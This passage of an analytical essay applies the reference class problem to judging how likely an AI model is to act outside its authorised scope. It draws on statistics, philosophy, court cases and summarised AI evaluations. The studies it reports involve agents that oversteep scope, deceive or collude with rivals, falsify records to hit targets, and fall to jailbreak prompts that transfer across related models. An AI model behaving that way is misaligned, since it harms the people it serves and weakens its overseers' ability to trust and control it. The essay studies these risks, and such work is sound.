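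The second objection is that the approach ignores where in an interval the true rate is likely to be. Wallmann borrows an example from an earlier critic. A company fills urns with balls, 51% of them red and the rest black. For its Taiwan division, we know only that the share of red is between 1% and 52%. We have to guess the colour of the next ball from a Taiwan urn. The company's figure is precise and lies inside the division's interval, so Kyburg and Teng's approach gives a 51% chance of red. But black is the better guess if the division's share of red is below 50%, which is true for almost the whole interval.

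Thorn tries to estimate the narrow class's rate from the broad one's. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers, and we know that its command unit of ten includes either two or three of them. Of all the possible groups of ten soldiers with two or three such officers, slightly more than half have two. Thorn treats these proportions as probabilities for the command unit and gets an expected share just under the company's 25%.

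Wallmann replies that this method gives the broad class far too much influence because most arbitrary groups resemble the whole. If the command unit included either two or seven officers, the method would give an expected share of 20.3%, which practically rules out seven. But people single out classes such as a command unit because they expect them to be different, and they are often right. Smoking rates, for example, vary with age and education. Likewise, we group models by their shared base because we think the base makes a difference.

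Wallmann's own proposal starts from how widely rates vary among the narrower classes that people actually use, and then updates on whatever data the narrow class itself provides. A simple version uses the same arithmetic as Carnap's rule, with the tier's rate in place of equal shares. If *m* of the *n* models on the base overstepped, the estimate is

(*m* + 0.2*λ*) / (*n* + *λ*)

where *λ* is large if narrower classes seldom stray far from 20%, and small if they often do. Take *λ* = 10, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 12 percentage points. Four clean models then bring the estimate down from 20% to 14%, and forty would bring it down to 4%. This is a simple form of partial pooling, in which a group's estimate moves towards the average of similar groups.

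This seems to be the best of the three treatments, because the small class gains influence gradually as its data accumulate, and we never have to declare it reliable or unreliable. But it requires a value for *λ*. Wallmann suggests studying how rates have varied across narrower classes in the past, and leaves the details to further research. For AI models, this would mean testing groups of models built on many different bases, whereas our example has four models built on one.

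### Choosing a class in court

Courts have had to choose reference classes in public, with lawyers on each side arguing for different ones. One much-discussed case is that of Charles Shonubi. Customs officers arrested him at New York's Kennedy airport in December 1991 with 103 balloons in his digestive tract, containing 427.4 grams of heroin. Newman (1997) gives the history in *United States v. Shonubi*, the ruling on Shonubi's second appeal. Jack Weinstein, the trial judge, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips. Under the federal guidelines, his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried on all eight trips, but nobody knew how much he had carried on the first seven.

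Weinstein first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. As Buchholz observes, this amounts to using a class that contains only Shonubi. The appeals court sent the case back because it wanted "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records or admissions. Weinstein then obtained data on 117 other Nigerians caught at the same airport with swallowed heroin during the same period, who had carried an average of 432.1 grams each. After hearing from several statisticians, he put Shonubi's total at between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and imposed the same sentence. The appeals court also rejected this and told him to base the sentence on the 427.4 grams alone. According to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997), Weinstein reduced the sentence that May.

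The court objected to punishing a man for conduct that nobody had charged him with, on the basis of what 117 other people had done. It was not troubled by a conflict between the two classes, which gave almost the same amount per trip. It did accept an extrapolation from Shonubi's own balloons, although a chemist had weighed the contents of only four. It accepted this partly because his lawyers had not challenged it, but Newman also points out that the extrapolation rested on what Shonubi himself had done. He did not rule out using data on other smugglers alongside specific evidence. The preference for evidence about the case itself also applies to AI models, although much of the court's caution concerns fairness to a defendant and does not.

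In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, the law professor Edward Cheng (2009) asks why the right class for Shonubi was Nigerian smugglers at Kennedy airport, when Shonubi also belonged to the class of all smugglers and the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge. Cheng also describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will want the court to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because their normal risk is low. The company will point out that she smokes, which puts her in a class with a higher normal risk. A jury would reject an arbitrary class, such as sushi-eating women with blue handbags, but intuition is little help in choosing between two sensible classes.

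Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. Suppose we want to predict students' grades from the hours they study. A straight line through the data may miss a real curve. A very flexible curve will follow every accident of the students we happened to observe, and will predict the next group's grades badly. Statisticians call this overfitting, and Cheng thinks that an overly narrow class suffers from the same fault. He proposes that courts use the scores that statisticians have developed for balancing fit against complexity. The one he recommends, Franklin reports, is the Akaike information criterion or something like it:

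AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities we estimate from the data, and *L* is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. A lower score is better. An additional rate is worth estimating only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1.

We can apply this to the 200 models by giving them a single rate, or separate rates for nested groups.

| How we divide the 200 models | Rates estimated | AIC |
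|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | 132.0 |
| The tier; all others | 2 | 125.4 |
| The base; the rest of the tier; all others | 3 | 125.5 |

Separating the tier from the other models improves the score by almost 7 points, while separating the base from the rest of the tier makes it very slightly worse. The criterion therefore selects the tier, as the error formula does, without requiring a guess at the gap. This is an advantage over Reichenbach's rule. But the margin is very thin, and the criterion relies on approximations that work best with large samples, so we should not expect much precision from it when a group has four members and no oversteppers.

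The choice of score can also change the answer. The Bayesian information criterion replaces 2*k* with *k* ln *N*, where *N* is the total number of cases, so with 200 models the penalty for each rate is about 5.3 instead of 2. On the counts in the table, both criteria select the tier. But suppose one more of the tier's clean models had been built on the target's base, making the base's count 0 of 5. The Akaike criterion would then select the base, and our estimate for the target would drop from 20% to 0%, while the Bayesian criterion would still select the tier. *Objectivity and Underdetermination in Statistical Model Selection* is about how to handle such conflicts. A court that adopted Cheng's proposal would first have to choose a score, and lawyers could dispute that choice too.

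Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best model. He thinks courts can manage without it, because each side proposes a class and the court only has to decide which of the two is better. But a safety argument for an AI model is usually written by the developer alone, who can choose which classes to mention, so even the best class mentioned may be a poor one. A regulator could reduce this problem by naming the candidate classes before anyone has seen the counts.

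Buchholz doubts that model selection removes the trade-off, because adding features to a classical statistical model still leaves fewer cases for each combination of them. He argues that some deep neural networks can avoid the trade-off because they can use very many features and still predict new cases well. But that requires much more data than 200 tested models provide.

Franklin finds Cheng's approach workable but questions its theoretical basis. He argues that simple models often predict well because they are smooth: their predictions change little between similar cases. Other methods achieve smoothness by averaging over nearby data, without limiting the number of quantities they estimate. He would rather start by asking which features are relevant, meaning associated with a difference in the outcome. Being a Nigerian courier at Kennedy airport was plausibly relevant to how much heroin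 Shonubi carried, while his job as a toll collector was not. The ideal class consists of the cases that share every relevant feature with the one being judged, and splitting it further by irrelevant features wastes data.

Franklin's method works when the ideal class has enough members. If base, training method and capability tier are all relevant to whether a model oversteps, the ideal class for our target consists of models that match it on all three, and there are none. Only wider classes remain, each sharing some of the relevant features with the target. Franklin considers the problem of combining their frequencies unsolved.

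## When overlapping classes give different answers

Venn imagines John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Venn supposes that living there harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Neither class contains the other, so we can't decide whether Smith should go by choosing the narrower class.

Venn thought that in practice we would follow the figure for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. But that judgement comes from medical knowledge, not from the two figures. Both figures could be correct whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen in Madeira died or nearly all recovered.

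An insurer could charge Smith either rate and still cover its claims over many customers, as long as customers did not choose their own class. Consumptive Englishmen who saw both tables would all apply as consumptives to pay the lower premium. The English class would lose its healthiest members in Madeira, the consumptive class would gain more of its least healthy, and both tables would be wrong. Something similar could happen if developers described each new model by whichever of its classes had the better record.

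### The overlap can have almost any rate

In our example, 30% of the models that share the target's training method acted outside their authorised scope, as did 20% of those in its capability tier. Suppose that four tested models share both its method and its tier, though none of them shares its base. Suppose also that the testers published only the total for each class. Those totals fit a table in which every model in the overlap overstepped:

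| | Same tier | Other tiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 4 of 4 | 2 of 16 | 6 of 20 |
| Other methods | 8 of 56 | 6 of 124 | 14 of 180 |
| Total | 12 of 60 | 8 of 140 | 20 of 200 |

They fit equally well with a table in which none did:

| | Same tier | Other tiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 0 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 6 of 20 |
| Other methods | 12 of 56 | 2 of 124 | 14 of 180 |
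| Total | 12 of 60 | 8 of 140 | 20 of 200 |

We can easily imagine an explanation for each. Perhaps the method makes models too eager to finish a task, and only those in the target's tier are capable enough to get around their restrictions. Or perhaps the method leaves models unsure where their authority ends, and those in the target's tier are capable enough to work it out.

The totals are more informative when the overlap is large. The method's class contains 6 models that overstepped and 14 that did not, so an overlap of ten could have any rate from 0% to 60%. An overlap of 18 would have to include at least four of the six, so its rate would be between 22% and 33%. If all twenty models belonged to the tier, the classes would be nested and the rate would be 30%. A small enough overlap could have any rate from 0% to 100%. *Probable Probabilities* (Pollock, 2007) explains the general result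 that two rates strictly between 0 and 1 are consistent with any rate in the overlap.

Publishing the results for the four models would help only a little, because four results leave as much uncertainty here as they did for the target's base.

### Risk scores that disagree about the same patient

Medicine offers good evidence of how often such conflicts arise, because doctors often have several risk scores for the same condition. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a comparison of two scores for the risk of death in intensive care, covering 11,320 patients. The scores were about equally accurate for the patients as a whole, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But the two predictions differed by more than 20 points for 19.8% of the patients, and by 10 to 20 points for another 19.1%. One score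 used 12 risk factors and the other 13, but they shared only three, so each score compared the patient with a different group of people.

Stern uses a group of six patients to show why accuracy for the whole group doesn't determine which risk estimate is right for a given patient. Three of the six will suffer some event, such as a heart attack. A score divides them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom suffer the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to do this, all equally accurate, but no patient is in the same group every time. Each patient who will suffer the event is in the high-risk group in six of the nine divisions and in the low-risk group in the other three.

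These disagreements can change treatment. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, cite a comparison of three established heart disease scores that doctors use to decide who should take aspirin. The recommendation depended on which score was used for at least 60% of the people who might receive aspirin.

More data does not necessarily make the estimates agree. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) used the same six predictors throughout to estimate the chance that a patient's ovarian tumour was malignant. When they varied only the random sample of patients used for training, the middle 95% of estimates for one patient spanned an average of 22 percentage points with samples of 400, and 4 points with samples of 10,000. When they also varied the statistical method, the way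 of measuring the predictors and the hospital that supplied the data, the range was 39 points even with samples of 10,000. The large samples were synthetic, modelled on real patients. Varying the choice of predictors, which the study did not do, might have widened the range further.

Chang, Diana and Tolbert recommend an algorithm called Reconcile. When two predictors disagree about some patients, it uses those patients' outcomes to correct whichever predictor is wrong. Like the methods Roth and Tolbert discuss, it needs many such cases, but the overlap in our example has only four models.

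### Kyburg: discard both classes

Kyburg's rules also cover classes that are not nested. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) describes an early attempt to program these rules. As before, two intervals agree if one lies inside the other, and we then use the more precise one. If they disagree and neither class is narrower, we discard both classes and look for another.

Loui illustrates the rules with the New York Mets baseball team. Suppose the team wins between 40% and 80% of its home games, and between 30% and 70% of the games in which a certain player bats. We can't use either interval for a home game in which he bats. We also can't use the range they share, 40% to 70%, because the team's win rate in home games when he bats might fall outside it.

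The same thing happens to our target. The interval for its method is 11.9% to 54.3%, and the interval for its tier is 10.8% to 32.3%. The tier's interval starts about one point too low to lie inside the method's, so the two disagree and we discard both. We also discard the interval for all tested models, 6% to 15%, because it disagrees with both of these narrower classes. That leaves the interval for the target's base, 0% to 60%, which contains all the others. We use it only because it comes from just four models, which makes it too wide to disagree with any other interval.

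In some versions of Kyburg's system, the answer can instead be the whole span of the conflicting intervals, which here is 11% to 54%. This is more informative, but we have no better reason to expect it to contain the rate in the overlap, since our two tables show that this rate can lie outside the range of both classes.

The answer is also very sensitive to small changes. If 13 of the tier's models had overstepped instead of 12, its interval would have been about 12.1% to 34.2%, which lies inside the method's interval. The two intervals would then agree, and the answer would be 12% to 34% instead of 0% to 60%. Wallmann made the same complaint about nested classes.

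Kyburg's system can also construct a new class from the two that conflict. We pair every model that shares the target's method with every model in its tier, and keep only the pairs in which both overstepped or both stayed within scope, because the target belongs to both classes but behaves in only one way. Both models overstep in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of all pairs and both stay within scope in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so we estimate the target's risk as 6/62, or about 10%. If we start from the intervals instead of the observed rates, we get about 2% to 36%. Loui describes this method as a kind of independence assumption. The 10% estimate is about half the tier's rate, although both classes have worse records than models in general.

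All of this depends on which classes we allow. We could put the target in a class with only the 180 models that stayed within scope. None of the tested models in that class overstepped, so its interval would be very precise and would conflict with the tier's. According to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Kyburg and Pollock exclude such classes by ruling out any defined with an "or". This also excludes some sensible classes. For example, Tay-Sachs disease appears only in babies from two distinct populations, and a doctor might want the rate for babies from either one. Someone judging a model might likewise want to group models trained by two nearly identical methods.

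### Levi's objection

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that the way Kyburg's probabilities change with new evidence violates a principle called confirmational conditionalisation. Roughly, the probability we assign after learning something should be the one we had already assigned supposing it was true. *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* reviews Levi and Kyburg's long dispute, which centred on whether an imaginary Swede called Petersen is a Protestant.

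To see the difficulty, suppose we ignore the record for the target's method and know that exactly 20% of models in its tier overstep. We also know that the rate among models that share both its tier and its method is 10%, 25% or 30%, but we don't know which. The range from 10% to 30% contains 20%, so Kyburg's rules give the tier's more precise figure of 20%.

Suppose we now learn that the rate in the overlap is not 30%. The remaining range, 10% to 25%, still contains 20%, so the answer stays the same. It would also stay the same if we had learned instead that the rate was not 25%.

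No single set of degrees of belief produces all three of these answers. To get 20% from the rates of 10% and 25%, we have to consider 25% twice as likely as 10%. To get 20% from 10% and 30%, we have to consider those two equally likely. The weights on 10%, 25% and 30% must therefore be in the ratio 1:2:1. But with these weights, the average of all three is 22.5%, not the 20% we started with.

Kyburg's approach accepts this consequence. *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013) acknowledges that there may be no ordinary probability function that fits the intervals both before and after new evidence, and holds that conditionalisation is not the only way to update. *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* also says Levi's charge is not enough to defeat Kyburg. In our example the mismatch is only 2.5 points, far less than the uncertainty in any of the records. Someone judging a model has more reason to worry about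 the width of Kyburg's answer, which runs from 0% to 60%.

Levi was also stricter about when a frequency can be applied to a single case. If 90% of Swedes are Protestants and someone draws Petersen at random from among them, he has a 90% chance of being a Protestant. That may not hold if Petersen came to our attention in some other way. Kyburg replied in 1983, in *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, that applying Levi's requirement generally gives trivial results.

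That reply seems right for AI models. A developer built our target deliberately rather than drawing it at random from its tier or from the models that share its method. If direct inference required a random draw, we could learn nothing about the target from either record and would have to rely on some other kind of judgement. *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* argues that Levi's account of such judgements is the defective part of his system. Still, Levi's requirement is a useful reminder that a developer may have chosen the target's features for reasons connected with the behaviour we want to predict.

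### Pollock: combine the two rates

Under John Pollock's theory of direct inference, too, conflicting inferences left us with no conclusion. He calls this "collective defeat" in the abstract of *The y-function*, but he came to think that we can often do better. Suppose Bernard takes two unrelated tests for a disease. A positive result on the first gives him an 80% chance of having it, and a positive result on the second gives him a 75% chance. If both are positive, the disease should be more likely than either result alone would make it, so it would be odd to discard them and almost as odd to settle on a figure between 75% and 80%.

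Bernard's case shows that the combined rate can reasonably lie outside the range between the two original rates. Venn expected people who belong to two conflicting classes to be "of a somewhat intermediate character" in most practical cases.

Pollock's formula uses three rates. Let *r* and *s* be the rates in the two classes, and *a* the rate in a general population that contains both. The expected rate in the overlap is then

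*rs*(1 − *a*) / [*a*(1 − *r* − *s*) + *rs*]

We can confirm this by counting the models in our example. Of the 20 that overstepped, 6 share the target's method and 12 belong to its tier. Of the 180 that stayed within scope, 14 share the method and 48 belong to the tier. If the two features are independent within each group, we should expect 20 × 6/20 × 12/20 = 3.6 of the models that overstepped to have both, and about 180 × 14/180 × 48/180 = 3.7 of the models that stayed within scope. The expected rate in the overlap is therefore 3.6 out of 7.3, or about 49%. The formula gives the same result, 0.054/0.11.

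The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *b* and *c* be the shares of the population that belong to the two classes. The share that belongs to both and oversteps is then *rb* × *sc* / *a*, and the share that belongs to both and stays within scope is (1 − *r*)*b* × (1 − *s*)*c* / (1 − *a*). When we divide the first by the sum of the two, *b* and *c* cancel and Pollock's formula remains. The sizes of the classes therefore make no difference, but the general rate makes a great deal:

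| General rate | Estimate from 30% and 20% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 10% |

If only 10% of all models overstep, both classes are worse than average, and each is a further reason to worry about the target. If 25% do, the method's record is slightly worse than average and the tier's is slightly better, so they largely cancel out. If 50% do, both records are reassuring. This last row matches the result from Kyburg's pairs of models, which was so low because using the pairs amounts to assuming that half of all models overstep.

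Pollock reports that Dempster's rule, a well-known method for combining evidence, makes the same assumption. He imagines a disease that affects 10% of people and two tests for it. A positive result on either test alone raises a patient's chance of having the disease to 40%. With the correct general rate of 10%, two positive results raise the chance to 80%. With a general rate of 50%, they give about 31%, so the second positive result would seem to lower the patient's chance of having the disease. Pollock appears to make a similar mistake in a later version of Bernard's case, where he combines 70% and 75% with a general rate of 60% and reports 87.5%. The formula gives about 82%, and 87.5% is the answer for a general rate of 50%.

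### Why related models strain the independence assumption

The formula relies on two assumptions. The first is that, among models that overstep, those that share the target's method are as likely as the rest to belong to its tier. The second is that the same is true among models that stay within scope. For Bernard, this means that once we know whether he has the disease, knowing the result of one test doesn't help us predict the other. This is plausible for two tests that work in different ways, because their mistakes should be unrelated.

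Each of our two tables breaks one of these assumptions. In the first, the overlap contains four models that overstepped, close to the expected 3.6, but no clean models, compared with an expected 3.7. In the second, it contains four clean models, close to the expected number, but none that overstepped. The published totals are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them that the formula's 49% is far from the true share, which is 100% in the first table and 0% in the second.

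Pollock treats independence as a reasonable default when we know nothing to the contrary. He argues that, of all the ways to choose groups from a very large population that match the known rates, nearly all give a rate in the overlap close to the formula's value. Similarly, subsets of a set of ten million objects can be any size, but 99% of them contain almost exactly half of the objects.

Wallmann's objection to Thorn, that the classes people actually use are not arbitrary, can also be raised here. Pollock recognises that the cases we care about tend to be highly structured and might all be exceptions. He replies that they are very unlikely to all be exceptions unless we know more about their structure, and that no fallible reasoning can offer a better guarantee. But with AI models we often do know more. For instance, a developer may use its newest training method only on its most capable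 models. The classes defined by training method and by capability tier will then share many members, whether or not those models overstep. The tier's record partly repeats the method's, so the formula counts the same evidence twice.

Pollock's theory allows for some knowledge of this kind. Among all living things, an organism with hair is much more likely than most to have four legs, because only animals have either trait. Pollock concludes that we should assume the two traits are independent only among animals.

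Suppose, similarly, that 100 of the clean models in our example are small and old, and that none of them shares the target's method or tier. We should then assume independence only among the other 100 models, of which 20 overstepped. The general rate becomes 20%, the same as the tier's, so belonging to the tier no longer affects the estimate, which is 30%. Including the old models raises the estimate to 49%, even though they are all clean and have little in common with the target. Choosing the general population is therefore another reference class problem, and a developer could lower the estimate by leaving out old models with good records.

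The formula also treats the rates of 30% and 20% as exact, which adds error if related models tend to fail alike. Six of the twenty models that share the target's method overstepped, but several of those six might have been built on one base model and failed for the same reason. The 30% rate would then rest on far fewer than twenty independent cases.

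## How alike the members of a class are

The rate in a class can mislead us about the target if the members differ widely, because it may be an average that fits none of them. It can also mislead us if the members are near copies of one another, since twenty of them may then provide little more evidence than one. Researchers have recently measured how alike the members are in most of the classes in our example.

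### Homogeneous classes

The philosopher Wesley Salmon worked out the standard vocabulary around 1970. A feature *C* is statistically relevant to a behaviour *B* within a class *A* if knowing that a member has *C* changes the probability of *B*:

P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*)

A class is homogeneous for *B* if no relevant feature divides it. Suppose 20 models share the target's training method, and 8 of them went through a longer version of it. Five of those 8 acted outside their authorised scope, but only 1 of the other 12 did, so the class is not homogeneous. The overall rate of 30% is a weighted average of 63% and 8%, and anyone who knows which version the target went through should use the rate for that version. If we instead split the class by month of release and find that 3 of the 10 models in each half acted outside their scope, the month is irrelevant and the split only makes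 the groups smaller.

Salmon recommended using the broadest homogeneous class, which we find by dividing a class by every relevant feature and nothing else. Franklin's ideal class follows the same idea, since its members share every relevant feature with the case at hand.

The definition needs a restriction, because any class in which some models overstep can be divided into those that do and those that don't, and no division could be more relevant. Salmon excluded such divisions because we would have to know the outcome to make them. He also distinguished classes that really are homogeneous from classes in which we merely know of no relevant division. For AI models, we can usually hope only for the second kind. A model's weights and settings fix how often it responds to a query in a given way, so the only class that is certain to be homogeneous in the strict sense consists of exact copies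 of the target.

A related idea, which Reichenbach named screening off, helps with classes that overlap. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, but once we know that the air pressure has dropped, the barometer tells us nothing more. The drop in pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm. In general, *C* screens off *D* from *B* if *D* is relevant on its own but makes no difference once we know *C*:

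P(*B* | *A*, *C* and *D*) = P(*B* | *A* and *C*)

We could settle the conflict between the target's training method and its capability tier if we knew whether one screens off the other. If the method screens off the tier, the tier adds no information once we know the method, and models that share both overstep at the method's rate of 30%. If the tier screens off the method, they overstep at the tier's rate of 20%. If neither screens off the other, we need a rule for combining the two rates. Only four tested models share both features, which is too few to determine which case holds, but larger studies of other models can show which features tend to matter once we know the rest.

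### Programs as random draws

Software engineers met a similar problem when they tried to make critical systems more reliable. They had several teams write the same program separately and made the system follow the majority vote of the versions, hoping that the versions would not fail together. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical model of how well this should work. They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs its development process could have produced.

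For any input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those possible programs that fail on it. A program drawn at random fails on a random input with probability E[*θ*], the average of *θ*(*x*) over all inputs. Two programs drawn independently both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², so on a random input they fail together with probability

E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*)

where Var(*θ*) is the variance of *θ* across inputs. If every input defeats 10% of the possible programs, two programs fail together on 1% of inputs. If one input in ten defeats every program and the rest defeat none, each program still fails 10% of the time, but two programs now fail together on 10% of inputs. Teams that never speak to each other can thus produce programs with many failures in common, simply because some inputs are hard for everyone.

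For language models, the recipe plays the role of the development process, and each training run with a new seed is a draw. We used this idea earlier when we defined the target's rate as the share of models that would overstep if the developer made the target again many times.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes data that show how large the variance term can be. The study tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, after a radiologist had marked as high-risk the wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient if someone acted on them. Models that saw only the question and the options chose a high-risk answer 12.0% of the time. If every question had been equally risky, two models would both have done so on 1.4% of questions. But on 15 of the questions, more than half of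 the models gave a high-risk answer, and these 15 account for nearly half of all high-risk answers. From those 15 alone, we can calculate that two randomly chosen models would both give a high-risk answer on at least 4.1% of the 200 questions.

The same study grouped models in threes and took a majority vote. One group consisted of large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. When all three received the same reference text with each question, they gave the same wrong answer 9% of the time. The average error rate for that condition was 24%, so three models with that rate would all be wrong on only about 1.4% of questions if they failed independently. The reference text may have misled all three, which would be another way for unrelated models to fail together.

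Two models can therefore fail on the same inputs without being related. To find out how much a shared base or recipe adds to this overlap, we have to compare related pairs of models with unrelated pairs.

### Which prompts get past a model, and how often

Chang and colleagues compared the weak points of their 150 small models, each with a billion weights. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past safety training. For each prompt, they recorded how often the model answered instead of refusing, which gave every model a profile of the prompts it was vulnerable to. They then correlated the profiles of pairs of models and corrected for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 means that the same prompts are the weak points of both models.

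| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Recipe for pretraining, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither run nor recipe | 0.779 |

All 150 models had the same safety post-training, apart from the order of the examples. Some prompts are harder to resist than others, so even models with nothing else in common had similar profiles, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Sharing a recipe raised the correlation between two models' profiles by only 0.032, and sharing a completed run raised it by another 0.173. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was lowest between models with nothing else in common and highest between models that shared a completed run.

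The recipe mattered much more for how often a model fails overall. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in overall failure rates into three parts. We can do roughly the same for the models' profiles if we treat each profile as a sum of independent parts and leave out the 0.779 that all the models have in common.

| Source of the differences between models | Which prompts get past the model | How often prompts get past it |
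|---|---|---|
| Pretraining recipe | 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run, within a recipe | 78% | 32% |
| Order of post-training examples | 7% | 19% |

The figures in the last column are too uncertain for us to be sure that the recipe matters more than the run for the overall rate. The interval is 12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the run. The contrast between the columns is still large. We can learn a good deal about how often a new model will fail from other models with the same recipe, but to predict which prompts it will fail on, we should look at models built on the same base.

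Chang and colleagues took prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten and checked how often they got past other models as reliably. The rate was 75% for another model on the same base, 61% for a model from another run of the same recipe, and 59% for a model with a different recipe. So if a developer repeats pretraining on the same data, a list of weak points found in the old model would be only slightly more useful for the new one than a list from a model trained on different data.

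Two pretraining runs with the same seed can produce different models, even though they start from the same weights and read the data in the same order. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, and small irregularities in how the chips compute were enough to make the runs diverge. Models from these runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 for models on the same base. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, made no detectable difference. In Salmon's terms, the recipe almost screens off the seed, but it does not screen off the run, because two models with the same recipe are much more alike if they also come from the same run.

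A single model's failure rate is also a poor estimate of the rate for its recipe. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes by the overall failure rate of one model from each. In 23% of comparisons, this put the two recipes in the opposite order from a comparison using all six models per recipe. The typical error from using one model was 3.4 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes.

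### Four clean models again

The likeness of models on one base also affects how much the four clean models in our example can show. Our partial-pooling estimate depended on *λ*, the weight given to the tier's rate of 20%, and we had no good way to choose it. In the usual version of the method, *λ* depends on *ρ*, the correlation between two models on the same base:

*λ* = (1 − *ρ*) / *ρ*

Our earlier choice of *λ* = 10 corresponds to a correlation *ρ* of 0.09 and gave an estimate of 14%. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the recipe and the run together account for 81% of the variance in overall failure rates, and two models on the same base share both. If *ρ* were 0.81 in our example, *λ* would be about 0.23 and the estimate would fall to 1%, because a few clean relatives are stronger evidence about the target when the models are more alike.

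But we can't simply adopt the lower figure. The pairs in the study shared all of their post-training except the order of the examples, whereas the four models in our example share only a base with the target and may have had quite different safety training. The study also measured how often models failed across prompts, while our example counts whether a model oversteps at all.

The study was also limited to base models from one family of pretraining runs. The automatic judge that sorted answers into refusals and non-refusals missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, which a check against human labels lowered to 28%. Two of the authors also labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves. By those labels, pairs of models on the same base still agreed more than pairs from different runs, by 0.156, but the interval ran from 0.036 to 0.294. The main result held when the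 safety data was changed, and it also appeared at two smaller model sizes.

### Models from the same developer

Our table has no row for models from the target's developer, although Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 relied on such a class. Studies of commercial models have reached different conclusions about how informative that class would be.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 leading models in a simulated market. Each agent ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year, usually against three competitors, and could email them. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false statement of fact, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude on prices, and they checked factual claims against the simulator's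 records. Of 2,583 emails, 12.6% were misaligned.

| Developer | Models | Average rate | Standard deviation among its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.2% | 12.7 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.9% | 4.6 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.2% | 12.8 points |

The thirteenth model was the only one from its developer. The standard deviation of rates among models from the same developer averaged 10.04 percentage points, while the three developers' average rates had a standard deviation of 2.17 points. In this setting, knowing who made a model gave almost no information about its rate.

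Three developers are too few to establish this generally. Even if the developer made no difference, we would expect averages of so few models to vary by five or six points through chance. The observed variation of 2.17 points is smaller, so there is no sign of a developer effect, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed. Some of the variation within developers is also noise, because one model sent only 21 emails. If its true rate were 12.6%, its observed rate would typically differ from that by about seven points.

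The simulation also shows that whether a class looks homogeneous can depend on the property chosen. The rate at which models sent misaligned emails varied widely, from 3.5% to 38.1%. But every model sent at least one in half or more of its simulated years. If we count a model as showing the behaviour when it does so at least once, as we do in our example, all 13 models showed it and the class looks uniform.

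The successive versions of one product form a narrower class, which seems more informative. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of agents on 40 tasks in which honest work would miss a performance target. In one task, the agent had to recruit patients for a clinical trial and could reach its quota only by inviting people who did not qualify or falsifying their records. One version of each task demanded the result, and the other only gave the agent an incentive to achieve it. A panel of other models judged whether the agent had deliberately broken its rules. The researchers ran the same tasks on nine pairs of models, each a current model and its predecessor.

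The share of runs with a violation rose in four of the nine pairs and fell in five, and the researchers stress that a new version is not reliably safer than the old one. The size of the changes matters more than their direction when judging a model by its relatives. A successor's rate differed from its predecessor's by about 8 percentage points on average, while two successors from different product lines differed by about 20, so the predecessor was a much better guide than a model from another line.

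A predecessor's violation rate could still be a badly misleading guide to its successor's. OpenAI's GPT line went from 6.3% with version 5.1 to 21.2% with version 5.5, and xAI's Grok line went from 40.0% to 62.8%. Only these two increases were clearly larger than sampling noise. The GPT result is a warning for arguments like Anthropic's, because the predecessor's low rate did not carry over. Anthropic's Opus line stayed near zero, with 1.3% for version 4.5 and no violations in 80 runs for version 4.7.

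### Capability and developer together

A capability tier would be an informative class if equally capable models tended to behave alike. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using two exams of general and scientific knowledge and a set of fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among their first 21 models, capability and good behaviour had a rank correlation of −0.45, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 models they added later, and −0.16 across all 40.

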